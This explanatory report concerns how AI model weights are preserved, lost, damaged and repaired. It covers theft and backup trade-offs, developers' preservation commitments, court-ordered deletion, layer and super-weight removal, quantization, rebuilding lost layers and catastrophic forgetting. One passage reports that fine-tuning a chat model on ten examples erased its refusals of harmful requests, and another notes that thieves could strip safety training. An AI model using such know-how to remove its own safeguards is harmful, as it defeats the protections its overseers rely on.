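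### The conflict between secrecy and durability

Developers of closed models want to prevent theft of the weights because a thief could strip out the safety training and run the model without the developer's restrictions, and nobody could take the copy back. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research organisation RAND, recommends gathering all copies of the weights on a limited number of closely monitored systems and reducing the number of people with access. It also defines five levels of security, from protection against amateurs to protection against a state that has made the developer a priority target.

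In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and model weights, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most leading developers were finishing the second security level and working towards the third, which covers advanced criminal groups and insiders. Some closed weights were still on researchers' laptops, though she expected developers to move them back into data centres. This would improve security, but a forgotten copy on a laptop is also a backup, and it might be the only one to survive a mistaken command in the data centre.

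To estimate how much safety from loss a developer gives up by keeping few copies, suppose that each copy has a 0.5% chance per year of being stolen, independently of the others. As in the earlier example, each copy also has a 1% risk of being lost, a tenth of it shared between copies. These figures are only illustrative.

| Copies | Chance of losing all of them in a year | Chance that somebody steals at least one |
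|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 0.11% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 0.10% | 1.5% |
| 10 | 0.10% | 4.9% |

Each extra copy adds about the same risk of theft, but copies beyond the second hardly reduce the risk of loss. With these numbers, guarding against loss conflicts only slightly with guarding against theft, since two or three well-separated copies provide most of the protection against loss. A developer that regards theft as far worse than loss might still keep only one copy, because it could retrain a lost model, at great cost, but could never recall a stolen one.

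Guidance published in 2024 by the US National Security Agency and partner agencies advises operators of AI systems to isolate the storage of model weights. For disaster recovery, it also recommends backups that nobody can alter, especially of logs. It doesn't specify how many copies of the weights to keep or how far apart to store them. Thiergart's talk covers theft and sabotage rather than backups, but her concern about sabotage is a good argument for keeping backups. She warned that a developer attacked at a critical moment might need days, weeks or months to recover, and might never catch up. A clean copy of the weights, out of the attacker's reach, would remove one cause of delay.

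A closed model in active use has more copies than those in its archive. Every group of chips that runs the model holds the full weights in memory, and a popular service runs many such groups in several data centres. These copies make an accidental total loss unlikely, unless one wrong command reaches them all. When the operator retires the model, it loads the successor onto the same machines. Only the archived copies are left, and the company has less commercial reason to look after them.

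### Retirement and promises to preserve

On 4 November 2025, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, promised to preserve the weights of every model it has released to the public, including retired ones, for at least as long as the company exists. The promise also covers models used significantly within the company from that date on. Anthropic could still delete experimental models that few people used and the intermediate checkpoints of well-known models.

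Anthropic distinguishes between storing a model's weights and offering the model to users. Haggstrom's *On model weight preservation* quotes Anthropic as explaining that the cost of keeping models available to users grows roughly in line with the number of models. Storing the weights costs far less. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, it was the first model to go through the full retirement process, which includes an interview with the model. The promise to preserve weights still stood in August 2026, when Anthropic also said in *Model deprecations* that it hoped to make past models publicly available again.

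Other developers had promised less, at least when Anthropic made its announcement. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, called the steps better than anything he had seen from another AI company. This is one commentator's impression, and other companies may well keep their old weights without saying so. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then brought it back within days after users complained, so it must have kept the weights. xAI went further and published the weights of Grok 2.5 in 2025, after newer versions had replaced it. Publishing the weights protects an old model better than a promise to keep them, but the developer can no longer control who uses it.

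A developer's promise to keep a model's weights for as long as the company exists offers little protection if the company fails. In an insolvency the weights are an asset, and whoever winds up the business will try to sell them to repay creditors. The buyer may keep them, publish them or delete them. If there is no buyer, someone must keep paying for storage, or the cloud provider will eventually delete the files. Business customers who depend on a supplier's software sometimes have its source code placed with a neutral third party, which hands it over if the supplier collapses. A developer could do the same with weights, but the third party would need security as good as the developer's own, because its copy could also be stolen.

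### Deletion by order

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has forced several companies to delete models as well as data, reasoning that a company should not keep benefiting from information it obtained improperly. Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, had used customers' pictures to develop face recognition, and its 2021 settlement required it to delete the resulting models and algorithms. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, had to delete algorithms derived from data it had collected from children without their parents' permission.

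The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for shoplifters. In 2023 the FTC ordered it to delete the images and anything developed from them, and to tell third parties to do the same. If such an order also covers training data, replacing the model becomes harder.

None of these cases involved a large language model, but one could. In its 2023 lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, *The New York Times* asked the court to order the destruction of models trained on its articles. If a court ordered this for a closed model and the company complied, every copy could be gone within days. The same order against an open-weight model would bind the developer and perhaps the websites that host it. Judging by LLaMA and Stable Diffusion, most other holders would keep their copies, and a court would struggle to identify those holders.

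### If every closed model vanished

No single event is likely to destroy every closed model, since rival companies hold them in different data centres and several countries. If one did, open models would remain. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that these trail the best closed models by about four months. If that still held and all closed models vanished in October 2026, the best open models would match the closed ones of about June 2026 on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). Even if the true lag were three times as long, they would match the closed models of autumn 2025.

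A lag of this kind is based on test scores. Developers can tune a model to well-known tests, so an open model with the same score may do worse on unfamiliar work. An overall score can also hide gaps in particular skills. If the best closed models are much better at, say, finding security flaws, people who use them for that would fall back more than four months. The lag also leaves out private models, because Epoch can only compare models that somebody has tested.

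It also does not measure how long users would take to switch to open models. A business that had built its product around a closed model would have to rewrite its instructions, reconnect its tools and repeat its tests. It would also lose any version that the developer had fine-tuned for it. Users would all be switching at once and competing for servers to run the open models.

Open developers might also take longer than four months to reach the lost level, because they would no longer have closed models to learn from. Some now train on the outputs of closed models or copy ideas that a closed release has shown to work. The closed developers, however, would still have their staff, data and chips, and could start from the best open weights.

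## What happens when part of the weights is damaged

A weights file with missing or wrong numbers can still be worth keeping, depending as much on where the damage is as on how extensive it is. Researchers removed 40% of a language model's layers, and it did almost as well as before on a test of general knowledge. Others made a model write gibberish by setting a single weight to zero.

### Why a model can lose a layer

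For each token, the software keeps a row of numbers, usually several thousand. Every layer reads the row, calculates a correction and adds it:

row after the layer = row before the layer + correction

Engineers call this a residual connection. After the last layer, the row equals the starting row plus every layer's correction. If a layer is missing, the software can skip it, and the sum lacks one correction out of dozens. The later layers then receive a row that differs from the ones they received in training, so the damage stays small only if the missing correction was small.

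In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024), Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in models with 124 million to 6.9 billion weights from the GPT-2, Pythia and Phi families. Without retraining, the altered models kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy on a million tokens of text. Swapping two layers did less harm than deleting one, and models with more layers were more robust. However, deleting or swapping the first layer ruined the predictions. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) had also found that only the loss of the first layer mattered much.

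Lad and colleagues suspect that training creates many overlapping paths through the network, which jointly determine the next token. GPT-2 models were more robust than Pythia models, perhaps because GPT-2's training randomly switched off parts of the network, which discouraged reliance on any one part. But GPT-2's layers are also smaller, so deleting one removes less.

Facts overlap in a similar way. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues of the neurons (small units within a layer) that encode particular kinds of relation. Each relation depended on many neurons, and some neurons served several relations, so switching off the neurons for one relation could disturb others. Such damage is more likely to make many answers less reliable than to erase only one fact.

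### How much knowledge fits into the weights

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on controlled sets of facts in a form like "USA, capital, Washington D.C.", and calculated that the models could store at most about 2 bits per weight. One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so choosing among 1,024 equally likely answers takes 10 bits. A fact of that size would use the capacity of five weights, although no particular five weights hold it.

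In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated that GPT-style models can memorise about 3.6 bits per weight. They used random data, which contains no patterns, so that a model could only memorise it. Their result differs from Allen-Zhu and Li's because Allen-Zhu and Li counted facts that a model could retrieve and use in other tasks, while Morris and colleagues counted everything memorised. Storing a fact so that a model can use it to answer differently worded questions presumably takes up some capacity.

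For a model with 70 billion weights, the estimates work out as follows:

| Estimate | Total capacity | In gigabytes | Share of a 140-gigabyte file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits of usable facts per weight | 140 billion bits | 17.5 | 12.5% |
| 3.6 bits memorised per weight | 252 billion bits | 31.5 | 22.5% |

Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that 14 billion bits is more than the English Wikipedia and textbooks contain together. This model could hold ten times as much, though it may well hold less in practice. Morris and colleagues tested nothing larger than 1.5 billion weights, and both figures describe models trained until they were full. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the method of Morris and colleagues to small models and got only about 0.8 bits per weight, which it reports as the amount those models reached, not as an upper limit. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites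 an estimate that also implies a much lower capacity, with about a trillion weights needed to memorise every fact in the public database Wikidata. None of these figures covers skills such as reasoning.

### Storing each weight with fewer bits

Most models come with 16 bits per weight, several times what the knowledge estimates require. Quantization reduces the number of bits by rounding, which makes nearly every weight slightly wrong. The simplest method works like this:

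1. The program takes a block of weights and finds the smallest and the largest.
2. It divides the range between them into equal steps. With 4 bits there are 16 levels and therefore 15 steps.
3. For each weight it stores the number of the nearest level. It also stores the block's smallest value and step size, from which it can later calculate approximate weights.

If the weights in a block lie between −0.15 and 0.15, each rounding step is 0.02 and no weight changes by more than 0.01. But if one weight in the block is 2.85, the steps grow to 0.2 and nearly all the other weights are rounded to one of two values. Programs limit this by using small blocks or keeping extreme weights at full precision.

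Rounding weights to 8 bits usually hardly reduces measurable quality. Allen-Zhu and Li found that their models still held 2 bits of knowledge per weight at that precision. At 4 bits, the loss is often small with a good rounding method, but it varies with the model and the task. Below about 3 bits, quality tends to fall quickly unless the model was trained for such low precision.

Rounding its weights to 4 bits each would shrink K2-Horizon-375B from 758 gigabytes to about 190. Nobody can recover the original weights from the rounded ones, but if every full-precision copy disappeared, a hobbyist's rounded copy would probably preserve most of what the model could do.

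### How much researchers have removed

*The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues, 2024) removed blocks of layers from models with up to 70 billion weights. To choose a block, the researchers ran sample texts through the model and measured how much each possible block changed the direction of the last token's row of numbers. They removed the block with the smallest average change, then briefly trained the shortened model to repair the mismatch between the layers on either side of the cut, a step they called healing. Healing used at most 328 million tokens, about as many as ten steps of K2-Horizon's pre-training. Each experiment could run on one chip with 40 gigabytes of memory, because the researchers rounded the model's weights to 4 bits and trained only a small number of added weights.

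When Gromov and colleagues removed layers from language models, scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, stayed almost level up to a threshold and then dropped to the level of guessing. The threshold was 45% to 55% of the layers for Meta's Llama 2 models, 35% for Mistral 7B, 25% for Phi-2 and about 20% for the Qwen models. These are all older models. The researchers suggest that models trained on more text for their size may have fewer weights to spare, in which case many newer models would tolerate less damage.

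The researchers also removed the deepest layers, except the last one, without measuring anything first. The scores fell rapidly before healing, but after healing they were close to those of the more careful method. Much of the initial damage therefore came from the mismatch between the layers on either side of the gap, which a little training could correct.

Models can also keep working after losing many individual weights. *SparseGPT* (2023) describes a method that sets at least half the weights of very large models to zero in one pass, with little loss of accuracy and no retraining. The method worked on a model with 175 billion weights.

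Perplexity shows how gradual the decline can be. It is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. *PIP* (2025) measured it while removing growing shares of Meta's OPT models:

| Model | Intact | 12.5% removed | 21–22% removed | 29–31% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 16.9 | 20.4 | 38.7 | 98.9 |
| OPT-2.7B | 15.2 | 19.5 | 25.0 | 44.6 |
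| OPT-6.7B | 13.2 | 15.6 | 19.8 | 35.3 |

The first eighth costs relatively little, later cuts cost more, and the smallest model suffers most.

All these researchers chose what to remove so as to do as little harm as possible. Damage from a fire or a failing disk would not be selected this way, so losing the same amount would usually be worse. Some methods also use information that would be gone after a real loss. *Efficient Expert Pruning for Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2024) kept four of the eight experts in each layer of the model Mixtral 8×7B and matched or improved its results on most tests. But part of the benefit came from merging the removed experts into the remaining ones, which would be impossible if the removed experts had been destroyed.

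### Single weights that a model cannot lose

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found that Llama-7B stops working properly when a single weight is removed. Setting that weight to zero cut average accuracy on a group of standard tests from 70% to 35%, close to guessing on many of them, and raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.7 to 1,211. When they restored the weight and instead removed 7,000 other unusually large weights, some of them larger than the first, average accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

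They called such weights super weights. Most of the models they examined had no more than three, and the maximum was six. The mechanism has several steps:

1. In an early layer, the calculation for a particular token produces an unusually large number.
2. The super weight multiplies it into a far larger one, which the layer adds to a single position in the token's row.
3. The residual connection carries this number through all the later layers, at almost the same size whatever the text is about.
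4. The number affects the later calculations in a way that makes very common tokens, such as "the" or a comma, less likely.

Without the super weight, these common tokens become more likely than meaningful words. Given the text "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81%, while the damaged model's most likely next word was "the", at 9%. When the researchers restored the huge number by hand but left the super weight at zero, the model recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the steps above explain only part of the effect.

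Subramanian and colleagues repeated the experiment on five models, removing the weights at the positions that Yu and colleagues had published, and all five collapsed. In OLMo-1B, removing two weights raised perplexity from 13 to almost 48,000. They also tested five other models, found no effect and concluded that super weights are not universal. The second test is weak evidence for this because they removed the largest weights, and a super weight is not necessarily among the largest, so these models may have super weights elsewhere.

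Mixture-of-experts models have a similar weak point. In *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, Su, Li and colleagues (2025) removed 10 of the 15,677 experts in DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length. The model's average score on difficult science, mathematics and programming tests fell from 75.6% to 1.8%. Removing 10 random experts left it at 75.5%.

The crucial experts produce the same kind of huge number, which the model uses to direct attention. Attention is the part of a layer that draws information from earlier tokens, and the shares it gives them must add up to 100%. When no earlier token is relevant, most of the attention normally goes to an unimportant one, often the first. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. When Su and colleagues removed the crucial experts, the sinks disappeared, so attention went to the wrong tokens.

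It is less clear whether mixture-of-experts models also depend on single weights. For a company blog post, *Language models are getting harder to kill*, Wesel (2025) removed likely super weights from several of these models, and only the Qwen3 model stopped writing coherent text. Its super weights were in the same three experts that Su and colleagues had identified. The test was small, and a different search method might have found critical weights in the other models.

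### The chance that an accident hits a critical weight

Super weights are so rare that scattered damage will usually miss them. If a model has three and an accident erases a random 1% of its weights, the chance of losing at least one super weight is about 3%. Otherwise, the model would probably get slightly worse, as in the experiments with removed weights. But if the accident destroys an early layer that contains a super weight, the model collapses, even if that layer is a tiny part of the file. The models in which Yu and colleagues located super weights do not include GPT-2 or Pythia, so the layer deletions by Lad and colleagues may make early layers look safer than they are in other models.

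An error that changes a weight can also do more damage than one that erases it. In a common 16-bit format, eight bits set the size of the number. One wrong bit among them can turn 0.01 into a number with 37 digits, which would swamp the rest of the calculation. A wrong bit among the last few would change the weight by a few per cent at most. Security researchers have shown that deliberately changing a small number of bits can ruin a model.

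An owner who has only a corrupted file should therefore avoid running it as is. If old checksums show which blocks are bad, setting those blocks to zero is usually safer than loading their random values, and the damage can then be treated as missing weights.

### Whether reasoning suffers before recall

Gromov and colleagues also tested their shortened Llama 2 model on school mathematics (GSM8K) and multiple-choice common-sense reasoning (HellaSwag). Both scores fell as soon as they removed any layers, even when the MMLU score hardly changed. The researchers suggest that the shallow layers hold much of the knowledge and that the deeper ones are needed for more complex calculations.

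Long answers give errors more chances to occur, which would be a simpler explanation. If damage causes a fatal error at one token in 10,000 and the model doesn't correct its mistakes, a 10-token answer fails 0.1% of the time and a 10,000-token answer fails 63% of the time. Gromov and colleagues tested this explanation by having the model write out its reasoning before answering MMLU questions. Those scores also stayed level, which is evidence against the explanation for that model. DeepSeek-R1 and other recent reasoning models write much longer answers, so accumulated errors probably matter more for them.

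In Su and colleagues' 2025 results, mathematics scores also fall more than general knowledge scores, but part of the difference comes from the scoring. Random guessing gets 25% on MMLU and close to 0% on GSM8K, so the table counts only the part of the MMLU score above 25%.

| Model without its crucial experts | GSM8K score | MMLU score | Share of GSM8K score lost | Share of MMLU score above guessing lost |
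|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 90% → 42% | 78% → 56% | 53% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 38% → 10% | 55% → 42% | 74% | 44% |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 57% → 24% | 68% → 42% | 58% | 59% |

After the correction, performance in mathematics is still clearly worse in two of the models, but not in Mixtral. So reasoning often suffers first, but not in every model or with every kind of damage.

Multiple-choice tests can also make a model seem less damaged than it is. When Subramanian and colleagues removed two super weights from OLMo-7B, perplexity rose from under 10 to 42,000, but the model still answered 60% of a set of school science questions correctly, down from 73%. It only had to assign a higher probability to the correct answer than to three others. Wesel found that the damaged Qwen3 model still scored above chance on MMLU while writing nonsense in conversation. Anyone assessing a damaged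 model should also have it write long answers.

According to *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026), models with many weights removed tend to fall into loops, repeating the same words or phrases. Ordinary fine-tuning restored some of their knowledge but did not reliably stop the repetition. The loops usually began abruptly, and replacing a few tokens at the start of a loop was often enough to return the model to normal output. Some damage may therefore be correctable while the model is running, without restoring the lost weights.

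### Rebuilding missing layers from their neighbours

Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *All is Not Lost*, developed a way to replace lost layers during training without a backup. Large training runs often divide a model into stages, each a group of consecutive layers on its own machine or machines. If all the machines holding one stage fail, those layers are gone. The repair, which the researchers call CheckFree, then works as follows:

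1. A new machine receives the weights of the stages before and after the missing one.
2. It also receives a number from each neighbour, the squared length of that stage's latest gradient. A larger number suggests that training is still changing the stage a good deal.
3. The machine fills each position in the missing stage with a weighted average of the same position in the two neighbours:

 new weight = (a × weight before + b × weight after) / (a + b)

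Here a and b are the two gradient numbers. If a is 3, b is 1 and the neighbouring weights are 0.2 and 0.6, the new weight is 0.3. Training then continues with the next batch of text. The learning rate for the rebuilt stage is 10% higher at first, so that the stage can move away from its makeshift values.

Replacing the lost layer's weights with the average of its neighbours' weights took about 30 seconds. Neighbouring layers make similar enough corrections that the average is a useful starting point, though it does not recover the lost weights. In a test on a model with 500 million weights, averaging worked clearly better than copying one neighbour, which was much better than starting from random numbers.

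Blagoev and colleagues tested models with 124 million, 500 million and 1.5 billion weights, divided into four or six stages. Losing one of six stages means losing a sixth of the layers. They simulated very unreliable machines, with a 5% to 16% chance per hour that a stage would fail. The cost in further training follows from their figures for the 500-million-weight model, if one divides the total training time by the time per step:

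| Chance that a stage fails in an hour | Steps needed if no weights are lost | Steps needed with CheckFree |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10,000 | 14,500 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 16,000 |
| 16% | 10,000 | 22,000 |

At the lowest failure rate, the run would have lost a stage roughly 70 to 110 times, depending on how many of the six stages could fail. Each loss therefore added about 40 to 60 steps, or around half a per cent of an undisturbed run. The largest model did not train to completion. After 30,000 steps with a 16% failure rate, its perplexity on web text was 17.6, compared with 16.1 without failures.

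CheckFree cannot rebuild two adjacent stages that fail together, because each has lost at least one neighbour. It also cannot rebuild the first or last stage, which has only one neighbour and does more specialised work. A second version, CheckFree+, can replace a failed first or last stage with its neighbour. For half of the training text, it swaps the order of the first two stages and of the last two, so that each of these stages learns part of its neighbour's work. The machines also keep copies of the tables that convert tokens into numbers and back. The swapping slows training slightly even when nothing fails.

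All of these repairs happened during training, when most of the weights were still changing and thousands of steps remained. A finished model would need additional training. Its file also lacks the gradient numbers, though a plain average would be a reasonable substitute. The method may work less well for mixture-of-experts models, since expert 5 in one layer is generally unrelated to expert 5 in the next. Averaging would also probably not recreate a super weight, because the neighbouring layers usually have none in the same position.

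For a finished model that has lost a block of deeper layers, the approach of Gromov and colleagues has more evidence behind it. The owner would skip the missing layers and fine-tune the remaining model on a few hundred million tokens of ordinary web text. This should restore much of the model's recall but not all of its reasoning. If another capable model is available, distilling that model into the damaged one could restore more.

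A single missing super weight should be easier to replace if its position is known. Apple's *The Super Weight* lists the positions for several open models. A 16-bit number has only 65,536 possible values, so the owner could try a range of them and keep the one that gives the lowest perplexity. The value need not be exact, since Yu and colleagues found that making super weights somewhat larger slightly improved accuracy. Training only the super weights is a poor alternative. When Subramanian and colleagues tried this on intact models, accuracy fell to the level of guessing, whereas small coordinated changes across whole layers improved it.

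Many private models are fine-tuned versions of a public one. If such a model loses a few layers, the public original is probably a better source of replacements than the neighbouring layers, because fine-tuning usually changes weights only a little. Yu and colleagues found super weights in the same positions before and after fine-tuning, and Su and colleagues found the same for the crucial experts. The owner could copy the lost layers from the original and then briefly fine-tune the result. This would also work for the first layer, which no method based on averaging can rebuild.

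## What a model loses when it is retrained

A model can lose abilities even when every chip and disk works. Training on new material changes weights that older abilities rely on, so a model may get worse at chemistry as it improves at law. This loss shows up only in tests of the old abilities, not in a checksum.

### How training on one task disturbs another

Each training step adjusts the weights to reduce error on the current batch only, so abilities the batch does not exercise have no influence on how the weights change. Because most weights contribute to many abilities, a change that helps with the new material often alters the model's answers to old questions too.

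A network with two weights is enough to show this. Its output is

output = w₁ × first input + w₂ × second input

In the old task, the inputs 1 and 0 should give 1, and the network has learned this with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0. In the new task, the inputs 1 and 1 should give 3. The program now trains on the new task alone. In each step it adds to each weight a quarter of the remaining error, multiplied by that weight's input:

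| Steps | w₁ | w₂ | Answer in the new task (should be 3) | Answer in the old task (should be 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 0.75 | 2.5 | 1.75 |
| 3 | 1.875 | 0.875 | 2.75 | 1.875 |
| Many | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The network learns the new task perfectly, but its answer on the old task is now twice what it should be. Weights of 1 and 2 would have solved both tasks. But any two weights that add up to 3 solve the new task, and training settles on the pair closest to the starting weights.

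Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described the problem in 1989. They trained a small network on sums with the number 1 and then on sums with the number 2, and it lost the first set while learning the second. According to the encyclopaedia article *Catastrophic interference*, they also varied the size of the network, the learning rate and the amount of practice, and froze some of the weights, but none of these changes helped enough. Hetherington and Seidenberg soon questioned how general the result was, because they got very different outcomes with other training procedures.

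### Lost knowledge and lost access

A lower test score does not show whether an ability has gone from the weights or whether the model merely fails to use it. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, separated the two by using invented people, about whom the model could know only what they had taught it:

1. They trained a new model on statements about 100,000 people, with six facts about each, such as birthday, birth city and employer.
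2. They fine-tuned it to answer questions about the same people. This added a skill but no facts.
3. They fine-tuned it on questions about 20,000 people who were new to it.
4. At many points along the way they took a copy, fine-tuned it briefly on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half.

Training on the new people took 62,500 steps. Within the first 150, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. But after the brief fine-tuning, copies saved during those 150 steps answered almost all the withheld questions, and a copy saved at the end of training answered 96%. The fine-tuning did not include the withheld facts, so they must have remained in the model's weights.

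Fine-tuning can remove a behaviour and then restore it. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 2 chat model on ten examples that undermined its safety training, and its rate of refusing harmful requests fell from 100% to 0%. Fine-tuning it on ten refusals then raised the rate to about 99%.

*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of how a model can lose so many facts at once. Before choosing a token, a model gives each candidate a score. Suppose it is asked for the home town of someone it learned about before retraining. The correct answer, Boston, scores 10, and the best of the new people's towns scores 7. All questions about home towns produce similar rows of numbers inside the network, so training on the new people also raises their towns' scores in questions about the earlier people. If those scores rise by 4, a new town scores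 11 and the model answers with it instead of Boston. The same happens for nearly all the earlier people. But the correct town still scores higher than the other old towns, so subtracting 4 from the new towns' scores would restore all the old answers together.

In their simplified model, this common shift begins at a speed of

speed = α × average error signal from the new facts

where α is the share of structure that all the questions have in common. If α is zero, there is no common shift. Training also changes each old fact in its own way, but these changes are smaller at first and point in different directions. They accumulate slowly and do lasting damage.

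In a test of this idea on a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, subtracting the average change in the scores removed the sudden collapse and left only a slow decline. Without this correction, the network partly recovered the old facts as training on the new ones continued. The network rescales each row of numbers to a fixed length, so a large common shift leaves little room for the part that identifies an individual. Once the network has learned the new individuals, the shift makes them harder to identify too, and training reverses it.

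Palit and colleagues saw the same rise and fall in OLMo 2 1B, an open language model, when they taught it facts about invented people. When they used real products and their manufacturers instead, the old facts did not return by themselves. A product's type helps predict its manufacturer, so the common shift remained useful and training never reversed it. But removing a single direction from the change in each block of weights restored most of the old facts, while removing a random direction of the same size did nothing. Calculating the change requires the weights from before fine-tuning, so this result is more useful as evidence about the cause than as a way to repair a model whose earlier weights are lost.

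### Relearning speed as a test

Comparing two amounts of training shows how much of an ability remains:

savings = 1 − (training needed to bring it back ÷ training needed to learn it from nothing)

If a model takes 1,000 steps to learn a skill and 50 steps to relearn it after retraining, the savings are 95%, and most of the skill was probably still there. Savings near zero suggest that the skill was lost. The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus used the same idea in the 19th century to measure his own memory of nonsense syllables.

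Retraining a network on part of what it has lost can also restore the rest. In *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, Hinton and Plaut (1987) taught 100 pairs of random ten-digit binary strings to a network with 100 hidden units, which took 1,300 passes through the list. They then taught it five new pairs in 400 passes, which made it worse at the old ones. When they retrained it on 50 of the old pairs, the other 50 at first improved almost as quickly. This also happened when they retrained it on only 10. Because the pairs were random, the retrained ones contained no information about the others, so that information must have remained in the weights.

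Each pair depends on many weights, and practising some pairs pushes these weights back towards their old values. Hinton and Plaut calculated the size of the effect for a simpler network whose weights had received random disturbances. At the start, practising one pair improves another by a quarter as much, on average, as practising that other pair directly. If someone retrains m pairs, each of them benefits from its own practice and from a quarter of everyone else's, while an unpractised pair gets m quarters:

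improvement of unpractised pairs ÷ improvement of practised pairs = 0.25m ÷ (1 + 0.25(m − 1))

The ratio is 0.94 for 50 pairs and 0.77 for 10, and it falls as retraining goes on. The quarter comes from inputs that are all 0 or 1. With inputs centred on zero, the effect between any two pairs shrinks as the network grows, although a larger network can also hold more pairs.

The savings test on a large language model needs a comparison with a similar model that never had the skill. Language models learn most new skills faster than untrained networks do, so fast relearning proves little unless the comparison model takes longer. The test questions also have to be absent from the refresher, as they were in the experiment with invented people, or the model may only have memorised the answers from it. Knowledge that developers tried to remove has often returned after further training, so a model's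 failure to answer is weak evidence that its weights no longer hold the knowledge.

### Replaying old data

The simplest protection is to mix old material into the new training. In the two-weight example, training on both tasks at every step would produce the weights 1 and 2. Someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model rarely has its original training data, but a language model can generate a substitute. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, trained a tiny model on four tasks in turn, such as adding and sorting digits. With ordinary training, the model lost each task as it learned the next. When they added examples of the earlier tasks, generated by a frozen copy of the model, to the new data, the model lost none of those tasks.

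For larger models they used

total loss = loss on the new data + λ × change in predictions on replayed text

The second term compares the model's probabilities for the next token with those of the frozen copy, and λ sets how heavily any difference counts. Marek and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model, while teaching it Verilog, a language for designing chips. They gave the frozen copy only the marker that opens a document, and it produced text resembling its original training data. When they used this text to compute the second term, the model learned Verilog and kept almost all of its general knowledge. Text from another model's training data worked just as well. However, training the model to predict that other text in the ordinary way made it forget more than it did with no replay, perhaps because it then had to learn that text too.

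Zheng and colleagues had less success with generated replay. They tried it along with other existing methods that don't store old data, and none raised accuracy on the old questions above 22%. Accuracy with no protection was 11%. The random samples may have covered too few of the 100,000 people. Almost any text reflects general language ability, but a person's birthday appears only if the model happens to write about that person.

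Replay also cannot create spare capacity in a model that has none. Marek and colleagues trained a model of 6 million weights on English with some Spanish, using 17,000 tokens per weight, and then fine-tuned it on Spanish. Whatever the value of λ, its Spanish improved only if its English got worse. A version trained on 20 tokens per weight improved without that loss. K2-Horizon-375B was trained on about 45 tokens per weight in pre- and mid-training, so by this rough measure it should have plenty of spare capacity. Small models that developers train for a very long time, so that a capable model is cheap to run, are more likely to have none left. Marek and colleagues report that some have been trained on up to 60,000 tokens per weight.

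A lower learning rate reduces forgetting without replay, but the same improvement then takes more steps. In one set of tests, halving an already low rate doubled the number of steps and brought no further benefit.

### Holding important weights in place

Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced another method, elastic weight consolidation, in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016). It makes changes to weights costly if the old task depended on them. The program adds this penalty to the loss on the new data:

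penalty = sum over all weights of (λ/2) × F × (θ − θ_old)²

- θ is the current value of a weight, and θ_old is its value at the end of the old training. Because the difference is squared, moving a weight twice as far costs four times as much.
- F, the Fisher information, estimates how strongly the old answers depend on that weight. The program runs old examples through the model, calculates how the log-probability of the answer changes with the weight, squares the result and averages it over the examples.
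- λ sets how much the old task counts compared with the new one. The division by 2 only simplifies the slope, which becomes λ × F × (θ − θ_old). Like a spring, the penalty pulls harder the further a weight has moved.

In the example above, the old task's second input was 0, so F is 1 for w₁ and 0 for w₂. The penalty holds w₁ at 1 and lets w₂ move to 2, so both answers are correct.

The method works less well when two weights have to change together. Suppose the old task has inputs 1 and 1 and should give 1, and the new task has inputs 1 and 0 and should give 3. Weights of 3 and −2 would solve both. But the penalty treats each weight separately, so it does not account for a change in one weight offsetting a change in the other. With λ = 1, training ends with weights of 2 and 0, which give 2 on both tasks.

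Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) replicated *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* in a paper with the same title, and confirmed that the penalty greatly reduces forgetting and slightly slows new learning. They used small networks and altered pictures of handwritten digits, a setting very different from that of a large language model. The method also requires storing θ_old and F for every weight, and calculating F requires examples of the old task.

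### Freezing weights and adding adapters

A more drastic but still only partial protection is to freeze part of the model, so that training can't change it. The first steps of new training had done most of their harm in the lowest layers. When Zheng and colleagues froze those layers, the model answered 44% of the old questions correctly after learning about the new people, up from 11% without freezing and twice the accuracy of the other methods they tried.

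Adapters leave all the original weights untouched. A common type, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), adds the product of two thin tables of numbers to a large one:

table used by the model = original table + B × A

A weight matrix with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns holds 25 million weights. An adapter made of a 5,000 × 16 matrix B and a 16 × 5,000 matrix A adds 160,000 trainable numbers, or 0.64% of the original count. Removing the adapter restores the old model exactly.

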